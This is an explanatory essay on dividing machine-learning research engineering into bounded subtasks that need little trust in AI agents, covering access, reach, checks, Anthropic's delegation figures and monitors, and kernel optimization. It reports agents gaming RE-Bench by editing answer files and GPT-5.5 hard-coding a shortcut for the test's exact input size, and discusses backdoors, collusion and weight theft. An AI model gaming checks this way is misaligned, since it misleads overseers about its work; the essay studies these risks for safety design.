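# Splitting Machine-Learning Research Engineering into Subtasks That Need Little Trust

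## What research engineers do, and what it means to trust an agent with a task

Machine-learning research engineering is the programming, infrastructure and experimental work that turns ideas into trained and tested models. AI agents now do much of this work inside frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. An agent here means a language model that can run commands, edit files and start other programs on its own. The best-documented case is Anthropic, whose model Claude writes most of the company's code and helps build its successors.

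That arrangement worries people who study AI safety, because an agent working on the next model might be careless or might have picked up aims in training that nobody intended. One proposal is to give agents only small, clearly bounded pieces of the job, such as speeding up one routine or fixing one bug, so that they need little trust. Judging the proposal requires knowing what the job involves and what a worker can access or change while doing it.

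### From raw data to a released model

Work on a large language model starts with data. Engineers collect web pages, books, code and other text, throw out spam and duplicates, and cut what remains into tokens, the short chunks of text that a model handles as numbers. They also decide how much of each kind of text to include, such as code or prose. Some of the data now comes from other models.

The training program's data loader fetches batches of tokens and feeds them to the processors. The model predicts each next token, the program measures the error, and an optimizer slightly adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. The weights are the billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them has, for most purposes, a copy of the model. The program repeats this loop for weeks or months and periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a snapshot of the weights.

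Most of the arithmetic happens in kernels, which are short programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor (GPU), such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Training programs call the same few kernels over and over, so even a small speedup saves a lot of money.

A frontier training run needs thousands of GPUs at once. Companies keep them in clusters, where a scheduler assigns machines to jobs. Engineers submit the jobs, watch the error curve, and restart from the last checkpoint when a machine fails.

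Before spending that much on one run, researchers try their ideas on small models. Many of these experiments are hyperparameter sweeps. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as the optimizer's step size, and a sweep trains models with different values to see which does best. After the main run comes post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Researchers train the model on sample answers and with reinforcement learning, in which a grading program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

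Engineers then test the model for ability and dangerous behaviour, and the company uses the results to decide whether and how to release it. To release it, engineers load the weights onto servers that answer users' requests, and keep those servers running.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides all this into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Research engineering includes all of the engineering and a fair part of the research, since the person who sets up a sweep also makes small decisions about what it will test. It is part of every stage, and each stage gives whoever does the work different opportunities.

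| Stage | A typical job | What the job often gives access to |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Remove duplicate documents | The training data, with the power to change it |
| Training code | Fix a data loader that skips files | Shared code that future runs will use |
| Kernels | Make one operation faster | A GPU for testing, and a place in the library that training programs call |
| Cluster jobs | Restart a crashed run | Compute, running jobs and checkpoints |
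| Experiments | Compare settings in a sweep | Compute, and the results that researchers act on |
| Post-training | Write tasks and grading programs | The scores that shape the model's behaviour |
| Evaluation | Build or repair a test | The test questions, the model under test and its scores |
| Release | Keep the servers stable | The finished weights and users' requests |

Companies could narrow most of the entries in the last column. For example, a laboratory could give an engineer writing a kernel access to only one file and one test machine, and have someone else install the result. The proposal to split up the work depends on limiting agents' access in the same way for each job.

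### One key or the master key

Suppose a building manager hires a plumber to fix a dripping tap in flat 12. She can lend him the key to flat 12, or she can save herself some trouble and lend him the master key. The repair is the same either way, but with the master key he could also enter every other flat.

An *affordance* is something an agent is in a position to do, whether or not anyone asked for it. The plumber with the master key has the affordance of walking into flat 30, even if he never thinks of doing so. For an AI agent in a laboratory, the affordances that matter include reading training data, starting jobs on the cluster and merging code (adding a change to the shared version that everyone uses).

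The *trust demanded* by a task is how sure one must be of an agent's intentions and judgment before assigning it the task, taking into account any checks on its work. Judgment matters as well as intentions because an honest plumber can still make a mistake that floods a kitchen. Checks reduce the trust demanded, so a building manager who can test a repaired tap herself can hire nearly anyone to fix it. Before giving a plumber the master key, she would want references or a camera in each corridor.

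A *subtask* is a part of a larger job given to one agent, with its own instructions, inputs and expected output. A *bounded subtask* is one with a fixed goal, limited inputs and tools, a time limit and a stated test of success. For example, a plumber might be asked to fix a dripping tap in flat 12 by five o'clock, and the test is whether the tap stays dry for an hour.

Anthropic gives each new model a test that is close to this pattern. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Agents are therefore already very good at some work of the kind the proposal would give them.

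The last term, *reach*, is how many later runs, models and systems a piece of work affects once somebody accepts it. Work that needs little access can still have wide reach. If the plumber has only the key to the boiler room, he can enter just that room, but a badly fitted valve there leaves the whole building without hot water. Similarly, the author of a kernel may need only one file and a GPU, but the finished kernel may run inside every model the company trains for the next year.

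An incident in the same Anthropic essay shows how far everyday practice can depart from the bounded pattern. After an ordinary software upgrade, training jobs started to fail by the tens of thousands. While they were still failing, an engineer brought in Claude and gave it little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changed one environment setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would have expected a person to take two or three days. The request was only for a bug fix, but the engineer had good reason to give Claude access to a cluster full of training jobs, because the cause could have been anywhere.

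### Ordinary software work, or the making of the next model

How much trust does a job like that demand? The answer depends on how one classifies it, and two classifications compete.

In form, the job is bounded digital work like that at any software company. Anthropic's own example of a task for a new employee is fixing a broken export button. Fixing a faulty data loader similarly involves a bug report, a few files, a test that fails before the repair and passes after it, and a colleague who reads the change. Companies have given such jobs to contractors and even unpaid strangers for decades, and have protected themselves with code review, restricted accounts and automatic tests. On this view, a laboratory can give such jobs to agents under the same protections.

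The repaired data loader determines what the next AI system learns from, so the job is part of making that system. The agent also does the repair in the same computing environment that holds the weights, the training data and the compute. With loose permissions, it could copy the weights, tamper with the data or use the compute for unauthorised jobs, none of which it could do while working on the export button.

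Neither the form of a job nor the product it contributes to is enough to determine how much trust the job takes. A bank employs people to fix bugs, but it lets only some of them work on the payments system. Classifying jobs by product would include too many, since the electrician who wires the data centre and the clerk who runs the payroll also contribute to the next model, and nobody thinks payroll is a matter of AI safety. The trust a job takes depends on the affordances it brings, the reach of its result and the quality of the checks, and these vary a great deal among jobs that look identical on a list of bug reports.

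Policy proposals already depend on sorting these tasks correctly. IFP, an American think tank, suggests that governments specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and give companies that cross a threshold an incentive to move resources elsewhere. This scheme needs a list of activities and a way to grade how dangerous each one is.

It is easier to find tasks graded by difficulty. Anthropic describes how its employees take on harder work with experience, from fixing a broken button, to pursuing a goal such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. This progression ranks tasks by how much judgment they take, which is only loosely related to how much damage they could do. Changing one number in a settings file takes almost no judgment, but it affects every training run if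 they all read that file. A manager can turn down a recommendation about next quarter, even though making it takes a lot of judgment.

### Epoch AI's list of tasks

The fullest public attempt to list the activities in AI R&D is *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which the research institute Epoch AI published in June 2026. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 jobs in the American economy and the tasks that make them up. Economists use it to estimate how much of each job a machine could do. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier laboratory is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed there is analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software. Epoch AI reasonably finds this far too vague to use for tracking anything.

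Its replacement has six categories that follow the research cycle, each with its own inputs and outputs, and more than sixty tasks spread among them. The fourth category, "Run", has three parts:

- monitoring runs, which means watching training runs and evaluations in progress, catching problems and restoring a run to health;
- hardware operations, which means keeping large clusters healthy, busy and quick to recover;
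- inference reliability, which means keeping the servers that answer users stable and fast.

Epoch AI also discusses quite different activities, including writing the code for an experiment, deciding which experiment to run next, summarising the main findings in a memo, and deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe. Decisions like the last require what researchers call taste. Epoch AI tried to divide the work especially finely around such decisions because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to make them.

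Each task carries a rating from 0 to 5 for how far Epoch AI thinks current systems automate it.

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for lookups or polishing; the work itself does not change |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the parts |
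| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end, with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective and invites others to replace them with something better. It also concedes that future systems might make progress in ways unlike anything human researchers do now, which a list drawn from human workflows would miss.

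Epoch AI's list is also limited as a guide to trust because it splits tasks according to whether their parts might plausibly be automated at very different times. That rule is sensible for forecasting, but it can leave work that needs very different permissions in a single entry. Monitoring, for example, includes both watching a run, which requires permission to read its logs, and fixing it, which requires permission to stop, change and restart it. An agent that only watches needs much less trust than one that does both, and a single rating for the pair would hide the difference. The levels don't measure the trust required either. Level 3 on the final training run of a new model might be a concern, even though level 5 on a harmless chore may not be. Anyone who wants to sort the work by trust can start from Epoch AI's list, but will have to divide the tasks differently.

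### How much Anthropic has already handed over

Anthropic has published more numbers on delegation than its competitors, partly because it went to the stock market in the autumn of 2026 and had to file a prospectus. In its June essay, it said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when it first released its programming agent Claude Code. In the prospectus, it reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic also said in the filing that Claude increasingly runs experiments, generates and processes training data, automates evaluations and safety audits, and reviews code. Delegation therefore extends to most of the stages in the first table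 above.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also does not state how much of the code goes into use without human retouching. Anthropic took the figure from internal records and acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The company sells Claude Code, so the figure also serves as advertising.

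The volume of code is an even weaker guide. Anthropic reported that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The prospectus gives a figure of more than 45 times for the following quarter, measured as average volume per engineer. That means much more code is waiting for review, but not that engineers are doing 45 times as much useful work.

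Anthropic built the R&D Automation Index to measure who decides what code should do, which a count of code barely shows. The index applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's own research and development, and Anthropic released the first results on 17 September 2026. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% is at level 3 or above. That leaves at least 64% at level 3, where a person still directs closely and joins the parts. None of the measured work had reached level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at that level would find a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person.

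*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Claude made the ratings. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then researched how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level.

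So the same family of models produced both the evidence and the grades, on a scale whose inventors call their own use of it subjective. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the level, provided that the grader applied the same standard in both months, because a consistently generous grader would have inflated both figures. But the difference between level 3 (close direction) and level 4 (supervision) is small, and most of the work falls just below level 4, so a slight change in habits or grading could move many tasks up at once. The 26% is best read as a sign of a fast and real shift, though nobody outside the company can confirm its exact size.

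An outside check followed in November from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People remained in control of the process and used the models largely as research assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The two figures cover different periods, and such self-reports tend to be too high. Still, the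 gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that much of the speedup on individual tasks does not translate into faster overall progress.

METR describes a lot of delegation under human direction, which fits the index, but readers can check little of its account. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

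Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor examines every action before it takes effect. That month it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards, looking for immediate threats and, Mint adds, for behaviour that develops gradually across many agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, most of it automated, and passes around 50 of them to people. The trust a task demands is the trust still needed after these checks, and software carries out nearly all of them, so the trust that Anthropic's tasks demand of Claude depends heavily on how good the monitors are.

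## The argument for splitting the work

Anthropic's monitors have to catch misbehaviour by agents that often have a lot of access. A laboratory that split the work would depend less on monitors, because it would arrange each job so that even an agent with bad intentions could do little harm with it. Spelled out, the argument for doing this has five premises:

1. Most of the valuable work in machine-learning research engineering divides into pieces.
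2. Each piece has an output that someone can check more cheaply than they could produce it.
3. An agent can do each piece with narrow access and little *context*, which is the information a worker needs to do a job well, such as code, logs, data, purposes and past decisions.
4. Pieces that are safe singly are safe together.
5. A trusted party can split the work and rejoin it at an acceptable cost.

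If all five premises hold, a laboratory can have agents do most of this work without trusting any of them very much. The trusted party in premise 5 is the *integrator*, the person or system that splits the work, merges the results or accepts the whole. *Recomposition* means joining the finished pieces and deciding that the result is acceptable.

### What the conclusion depends on

The conclusion can still hold if the first three premises have some exceptions. If nobody can easily check a particular piece, or an agent can't do it without seeing the model's weights, the laboratory can give that piece to a person and leave the rest to agents. The argument then covers less of the work, and with enough exceptions it covers only chores, which would be safe to delegate but not very valuable.

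Easy checking and narrow access guard against different harms, so more of one rarely makes up for a lack of the other. Narrow access limits what an agent can do while it works. An agent in a sealed container with no network connection can't send the weights to anyone. But it can still return code with a hidden flaw, and the container is no protection once a colleague merges that code. A good check on the code would find the flaw, but it wouldn't reveal that an agent with looser permissions had copied a file while writing it.

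The argument needs premise 4 because no other premise connects claims about single pieces to a claim about the whole job. Without it, even if every piece passed every test, that would not support any conclusion about the final model. An integrator who examines the whole closely can partly make up for this, but premise 5 then becomes much harder to satisfy, because the integrator would have to understand the work well enough to spot a danger that no single piece shows. An AI agent in that role would need the broad view and the authority that the laboratory was trying not to give to any agent.

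The extra work in premise 5 can also cancel the benefit. Suppose a job takes an engineer ten hours. She could instead spend an hour dividing it into six pieces for agents, twenty minutes checking each result and two hours joining them, for a total of five hours. If each check takes an hour, the total is nine, and she saves only one hour. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call this extra work delegation overhead in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents. They conclude that short, predictable and unimportant tasks are often not worth delegating formally. This is a problem for the argument because smaller pieces are usually easier to check and need less access, but there are more of them to describe, check and join.

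### Five tests for a low-trust subtask

A *low-trust subtask* is one that would do little damage even if the agent were careless or ill-intentioned. To qualify, a piece of work has to pass five tests:

- fixed scope, which means that the instructions state what to produce and what to leave alone, and the agent can't widen the job by itself;
- a sound check, which means that passing it really shows the work is good;
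- small reach, so that a bad result would not spread far;
- reversibility, which means that someone can undo the work and its effects;
- narrow access, which means that the agent gets only what the job requires, a rule that security engineers call *least privilege*.

Soundness is the hardest of these to judge. An agent might pass a check through *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on a test without doing what the test's designers wanted to measure. Tomašev and colleagues also list the threat of a worker that completes its task properly but plants a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone can exploit later. Checking whether the product works will not find the backdoor, because the product does work as promised.

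A laboratory might have two jobs to do. The first is to convert the logs of 500 old experiments to a new file format. In the second, the main training run of its next model keeps crashing, and an engineer tells an agent to do whatever it takes to get it running again.

| Test | Convert the old logs | Rescue the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scope | 500 files in, 500 files out | Whatever it takes |
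| Sound check | Convert the files back with an existing program and compare them with the originals | The error curve falls again, which could happen even if the agent had tampered with the data |
| Small reach | People who look up old results | The next model and everything that depends on it |
| Reversibility | Delete the new files and keep the originals | Engineers can return to a checkpoint, but can't take back a leaked copy of the weights |
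| Narrow access | A copy of the logs and no network | The cluster, the checkpoints and the training data |

The log conversion passes easily, as long as the laboratory keeps the converted files and deletes the agent's script. If colleagues kept using the script for new experiments, it would affect more work, and a check on 500 old files would be weak evidence of how it handles later ones.

The rescue fails every test, even though it might take only one command. A laboratory could narrow the task by giving an agent a copy of the run's logs, asking it for a likely cause, and having an engineer apply the fix. That is much safer, but it helps only if the cause shows up in the logs. Claude traced the crashes on Anthropic's cluster by experimenting on the running jobs, which it could not have done with only a copy of the logs.

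The five tests are matters of degree, and a very strong check can sometimes make up for wide reach. If an engineer has a mathematical proof that a sorting routine always sorts correctly and does nothing else, she can use it everywhere, no matter who wrote it. But no check on the finished routine can make up for having let its author read the weights.

### Research as a list of tasks

Versions of this view predate the agents that now write most of Anthropic's code. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined research and development as "A bunch of tasks to automate" in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), his book-length report on the idea, proposed that specialised systems could automate AI research piece by piece. He was arguing against the common picture of one general-purpose agent that rewrites itself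 until it outclasses everybody. Under his proposal, progress would still speed up, because better tools would help to build better tools, but no single system would have to improve itself. People would shift from building things to describing tasks and judging results.

Drexler's example of such a split is a system that designs machines. One part talks to the customer, and another turns the conversation into technical specifications. A third generates, simulates and scores candidate designs, and a shared library stores the results for later projects. No part's task is to change its own structure or pursue a goal in the wider world. Drexler expected real design systems to be divided more finely, since designing a computer chip takes different methods from designing an aircraft.

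He also argued that narrow access should work even though engineers can't read what goes on inside a neural network, because a component can't pass on information it never received, whatever code it might use to communicate. For instance, nobody could work out the text of an encyclopedia article just from knowing physics. An integrator who controls what enters each component therefore knows something about what can come out. Records of which tools a component calls provide another check, since a meal-planning system shouldn't need to look up how to synthesise a nerve poison.

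This part of Drexler's case has held up better than his expectation about abilities. He thought a system trained for one task would reliably lack skills far from that task, because developers wouldn't pay for skills it didn't use. Instead, laboratories have assigned general models to narrow jobs. A model that converts log files may also be very good at breaking into computers. Its instructions don't remove that ability, so the container and the permissions have to make the job safe.

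Drexler also argued that basic AI research needs little human intervention, since an algorithm or a training method does nothing in the world until somebody builds it into an application. People could set objectives and monitor results from outside without slowing the work. He was right about the direct effects, but a flaw in a basic component such as a training method could affect every model that a laboratory trains with it. By the time somebody builds an application, the flaw may be hard to trace.

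Around the same time, the nonprofit laboratory Ought was studying whether thinking can be split up. Its *factored cognition* programme broke hard questions into small, mostly independent ones, and gave each to a worker who saw little of the rest. People stood in for AI systems in its early trials. The idea was closely connected to amplification, a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which many copies of a weak but well-behaved assistant work together to do what one copy can't. Developers then train a stronger assistant to imitate the group, and repeat the process. Ought was testing a more ambitious version of premise 1 than a laboratory needs, because software is already divided into files and functions with fairly clear boundaries, while it's often unclear how to divide an open question.

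Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop splitting a task, which they call contract-first decomposition. A task is delegated only once there is a precise way to verify its result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complicated to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. For example, an agent asked to make a training codebase more reliable would have no clear way to tell when it had finished, but a short test can confirm that it has added a time limit to one function that sometimes hangs.

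The same paper describes how several features of a task affect how much trust it requires. Easily verified work can go to an untrusted worker, while open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive oversight. Work that requires little context is easier to isolate, so it suits less trusted workers. Irreversible work calls for stricter controls. An agent that delegates part of its task should grant only the permissions that part requires, such as read access to certain rows of a database. For the riskiest work, permissions should expire when the task ends.

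This design is sensible and close to the five tests, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* presents a framework and no experiments, so it doesn't show that the design works. The rule for splitting also assumes that splitting a task enough times will eventually produce pieces somebody can check. Choosing the next experiment might divide into a search of earlier results, an estimate of cost and a judgment about which idea is most promising. The first two are easier to check than the original task, but the judgment is just as hard. The framework allows a delegator to reserve such pieces for people, which keeps the scheme safe but leaves some of the most valuable work outside it.

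### Well-behaved parts and the whole

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised an objection to Christiano's amplification proposal that applies directly to premise 4. Imagine a large group of honest, kind people who carry out a computer program by hand, each reading a symbol, looking up a rule and writing down another symbol. The program might be designing a weapon without any of them knowing, so their kindness wouldn't affect the outcome. Letting them refuse steps wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know which ones to refuse. Good behaviour in the parts is therefore not enough to ensure good behaviour in the whole, and anyone who claims that it carries over in a particular system has to explain what else about that system makes this true.

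Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. But he argued that harmful behaviour has causes, in particular a process that searches for ways to reach a harmful goal. He thought one could start with weak agents that contain no such process and combine them in ways that add ability without creating one. He accepted that even well-meaning agents could jointly carry out a harmful search. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be decomposed, and he hoped experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

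Yudkowsky's objection also exposes a conflict between premises 3 and 4. Withholding context makes it harder for an ill-intentioned agent to plan something harmful, because it doesn't know where its piece will go, but it also prevents a well-intentioned agent from noticing that something is wrong. An engineer who knows what a filter is for may object that it will remove all the safety examples from the training data, while one who is only asked to drop the lines that match a pattern will probably do it. A laboratory that gives its agents less context therefore has to catch more of these problems itself.

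Drexler warned that some combinations of stable components could behave in unexpected, harmful ways, and he saw no sharp boundary between safe services and dangerous agents. He thought this risk was easier to handle than the risk from a single agent that modifies itself, since developers could learn which arrangements go wrong and avoid them. This is plausible where failures are visible and mild enough for a laboratory to learn from them.

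The integrator can also be the source of the harm. Tomašev and colleagues point out that someone with an illegal aim could break it into harmless-looking requests, and that the aim might become visible only when the results are combined. They are concerned about a malicious customer in a market of agents. Inside a laboratory, any agent with permission to divide a job and assign the parts would be in the same position.

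Delegated work is harder to control when it passes through several stages. If agent A gives a task to B, and B passes part of it to C, then under the framework A checks B's own work and also checks that B properly verified C's. A single integrator would be simpler, but it can become a bottleneck, and if it fails, the whole arrangement fails. Splitting the work therefore still requires at least one party that deserves a good deal of trust, even if the others need little.

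### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives a striking demonstration of fine splitting. It describes MAKER, a system the team built at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, which solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks required 1,048,575. Earlier tests had asked a single language model to write out the whole solution, and success rates collapsed beyond five or six disks.

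MAKER gave each agent one move to make. The agent received the rules, a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next agent. Even half a million moves into the task, an agent needed no record of the moves before the last one.

The team still had to deal with mistakes. At one error per 1,000 moves, a single pass would contain more than 1,000 of them. MAKER therefore asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer only when it was three votes ahead of every other. If errors are independent and the right answer competes with one wrong alternative, the chance of a perfect run is

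P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

where p is the chance that one answer is right, k is the required lead and s is the number of steps. With p = 0.999 and 20 disks, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of perfection, while a lead of three gives about 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step. Larger pieces are a different matter. The cost of this kind of voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent, because two long answers rarely match exactly.

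The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. In the team's tests, about one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter ones. Discarding these answers helped mostly by reducing the number of moves on which several votes were wrong together. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, but the system completed all the moves without an error. It used GPT-4.1-mini, which was a small and cheap model even in 2025.

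Meyerson and colleagues think the same approach could make powerful AI safer. If each agent has a tiny, clearly defined job, developers can strictly limit what it sees and affects, which makes the agent easier to contain and audit. Separate agents working on each step would have less opportunity to collude. Small models could do most of the work, and they may lack the dangerous abilities of large ones.

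The experiment shows that splitting and voting can remove random mistakes, but it did not test the safety claim, because no agent had a reason to misbehave or anything worth stealing. Voting also works only when the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. Every agent in MAKER ran on the same model, so if that model had learned to give a certain harmful answer, its copies would all have voted for it. The paper recommends mixing models to make their errors less alike, which would probably also help against deliberate harm if the models don't share harmful tendencies.

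The puzzle could also be split into steps in advance, since each move is one step and a known strategy determines every move. The team put that strategy into each agent's instructions because it wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan rather than invent one. The team treats finding good decompositions as an open problem. In machine-learning engineering, finding the subtasks is often a large part of the job. Nobody could have listed the steps of Claude's search for the crash at Anthropic beforehand, because the result of each trial determined what to try next.

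The puzzle has other convenient features that are rare in a laboratory. The position of the 20 disks contains everything an agent needs to know, while understanding a bug in training code may require knowing about a decision somebody made last year. Each move has one right answer, so the system can count votes by comparing text, but two good engineers will usually fix the same bug with different code. Combining the moves takes no judgment because each agent's output is the next agent's input.

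In a preliminary extension, Meyerson and colleagues had agents propose ways to split a problem and other agents vote on the proposals. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers. This is a step towards splitting problems automatically, though multiplication also has a well-known decomposition.

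## Kernel optimization: a narrow task with a clear test

Speeding up a GPU kernel is more like solving the Towers of Hanoi puzzle than most laboratory work is. The goal is clear, an agent needs only a few files and a test machine, and a program can compare the result with a version that already works. Kernel optimization is therefore a strong candidate for a machine-learning engineering task that needs little trust.

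### How a kernel gets faster

A GPU running a kernel performs thousands of small calculations at once, but moving numbers between its main memory and arithmetic circuits often takes longer than the arithmetic. Kernel writers therefore try to move each number as few times as possible. They also choose how to cut a large table into tiles that fit in the small, fast memory beside the circuits.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to build neural networks, computed a common formula called GELU by running seven kernels in a row, each of which read the whole table from memory and wrote a new one back. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a single kernel that read the table once, did all seven calculations and wrote out the answer. The new kernel ran 8.5 times as fast.

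Making one kernel faster speeds up the whole model by much less. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a coding agent of the same name, which made a matrix-multiplication kernel in Google's Gemini models 23% faster. Gemini's training time fell by 1%, which suggests that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of it. Still, a 1% cut would save almost a day of a 90-day run on thousands of GPUs.

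An agent usually works on a kernel in a loop:

1. The agent rewrites the code.
2. A compiler turns the code into instructions for the GPU, or reports an error.
3. A test program gives the same inputs to the new kernel and to a trusted reference version, and compares the outputs.
4. If the outputs are close enough, the test program times the new kernel. Zhang and colleagues run each kernel three times to warm up the GPU and then average ten timed runs.
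5. The agent reads the results and tries again.

The 2026 paper *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes how AlphaEvolve runs this loop on many candidates. An engineer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. Language models propose changes, and the system compiles and scores them. Only the best correct programs go back into the pool from which later attempts start.

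### What agents have achieved

METR's RE-Bench, one of the earlier tests, gave agents research-engineering jobs that take human experts hours, such as writing custom GPU kernels. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) reports that agents on RE-Bench sometimes tried to game the score by changing the files that held the correct answers or by manipulating numerical precision.

AlphaEvolve's Gemini result, from May 2025, involved real training. The agent changed the rule for cutting a large multiplication into tiles. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that the agent had no description of the hardware and learned only from measured running times. Google also reported a speed-up of up to 32.5% for FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention, the operation that relates each token in a text to the others. It said that such work now took days of automated experiments instead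 of weeks of experts' time. These are the company's own figures. By July 2026 Google was selling the agent to its cloud customers. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) explains that each customer defines the evaluation function. The quality of the check therefore depends on the customer.

Anthropic's speed-up test covers a complete program for training a small model, so Claude can save time anywhere in the program, not just in the kernels. Claude's speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year, compared with 4 times for a skilled person. The comparison is fair because everyone starts from the same code. The size of the speed-up means less, since Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and should not be read as a speed-up of real training.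 Engineers have already tuned the code for frontier training runs, which is partly why AlphaEvolve's 1% improvement was worth announcing.

Results on KernelBench, a public benchmark, show how much the starting point matters. The benchmark has 250 problems, ranging from single operations to complete small models, and asks for kernels that beat PyTorch. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford gave the problems to seven models and kept the fastest correct answer out of five. Under the usual rules, GPT-5.5's kernels ran 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. The team then turned on TF32, a standard setting that lets Nvidia GPUs multiply matrices faster with a negligible loss of accuracy, and tested the kernels on a wider range of inputs. GPT-5.5's average dropped to 0.88, slower than PyTorch, and no other model did better.

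The models in that study wrote each kernel in one attempt, without running it, so the result is little evidence of how an agent that can test and revise its work would perform. They also did better in a 16-bit number format where PyTorch already uses the GPU's fast circuits. In that format, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on chains of operations. Current models can clearly write fast kernels, but a reported speed-up means little without knowing what the new kernel was compared with.

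### Passing without doing the work

The largest speed-up in the KernelBench study was 374-fold, on ReLU, an operation that replaces every negative number in a table with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, and GPT-5.5's instructions showed this. The model's code checked whether the table had the exact dimensions used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216. If so, it returned the table unchanged, which is correct when no number is negative. For any other size, it ran a proper ReLU kernel.

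This code would have passed a test with tables of other sizes, because it computes those correctly. Zhang and colleagues caught it by keeping the size and making the numbers negative. An engineer could also have caught it with arithmetic. The table holds about 1.6 billion numbers of four bytes each, and the GPU in the study moves at most 4.8 terabytes a second, so reading and writing the table takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. For a kernel that does the full computation to be 374 times faster than PyTorch, PyTorch would have to take a full second. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends checking whether a claimed speed makes sense. This works well against absurd claims, but it can miss a shortcut that saves 10%, because ordinary good engineering can save that much too.

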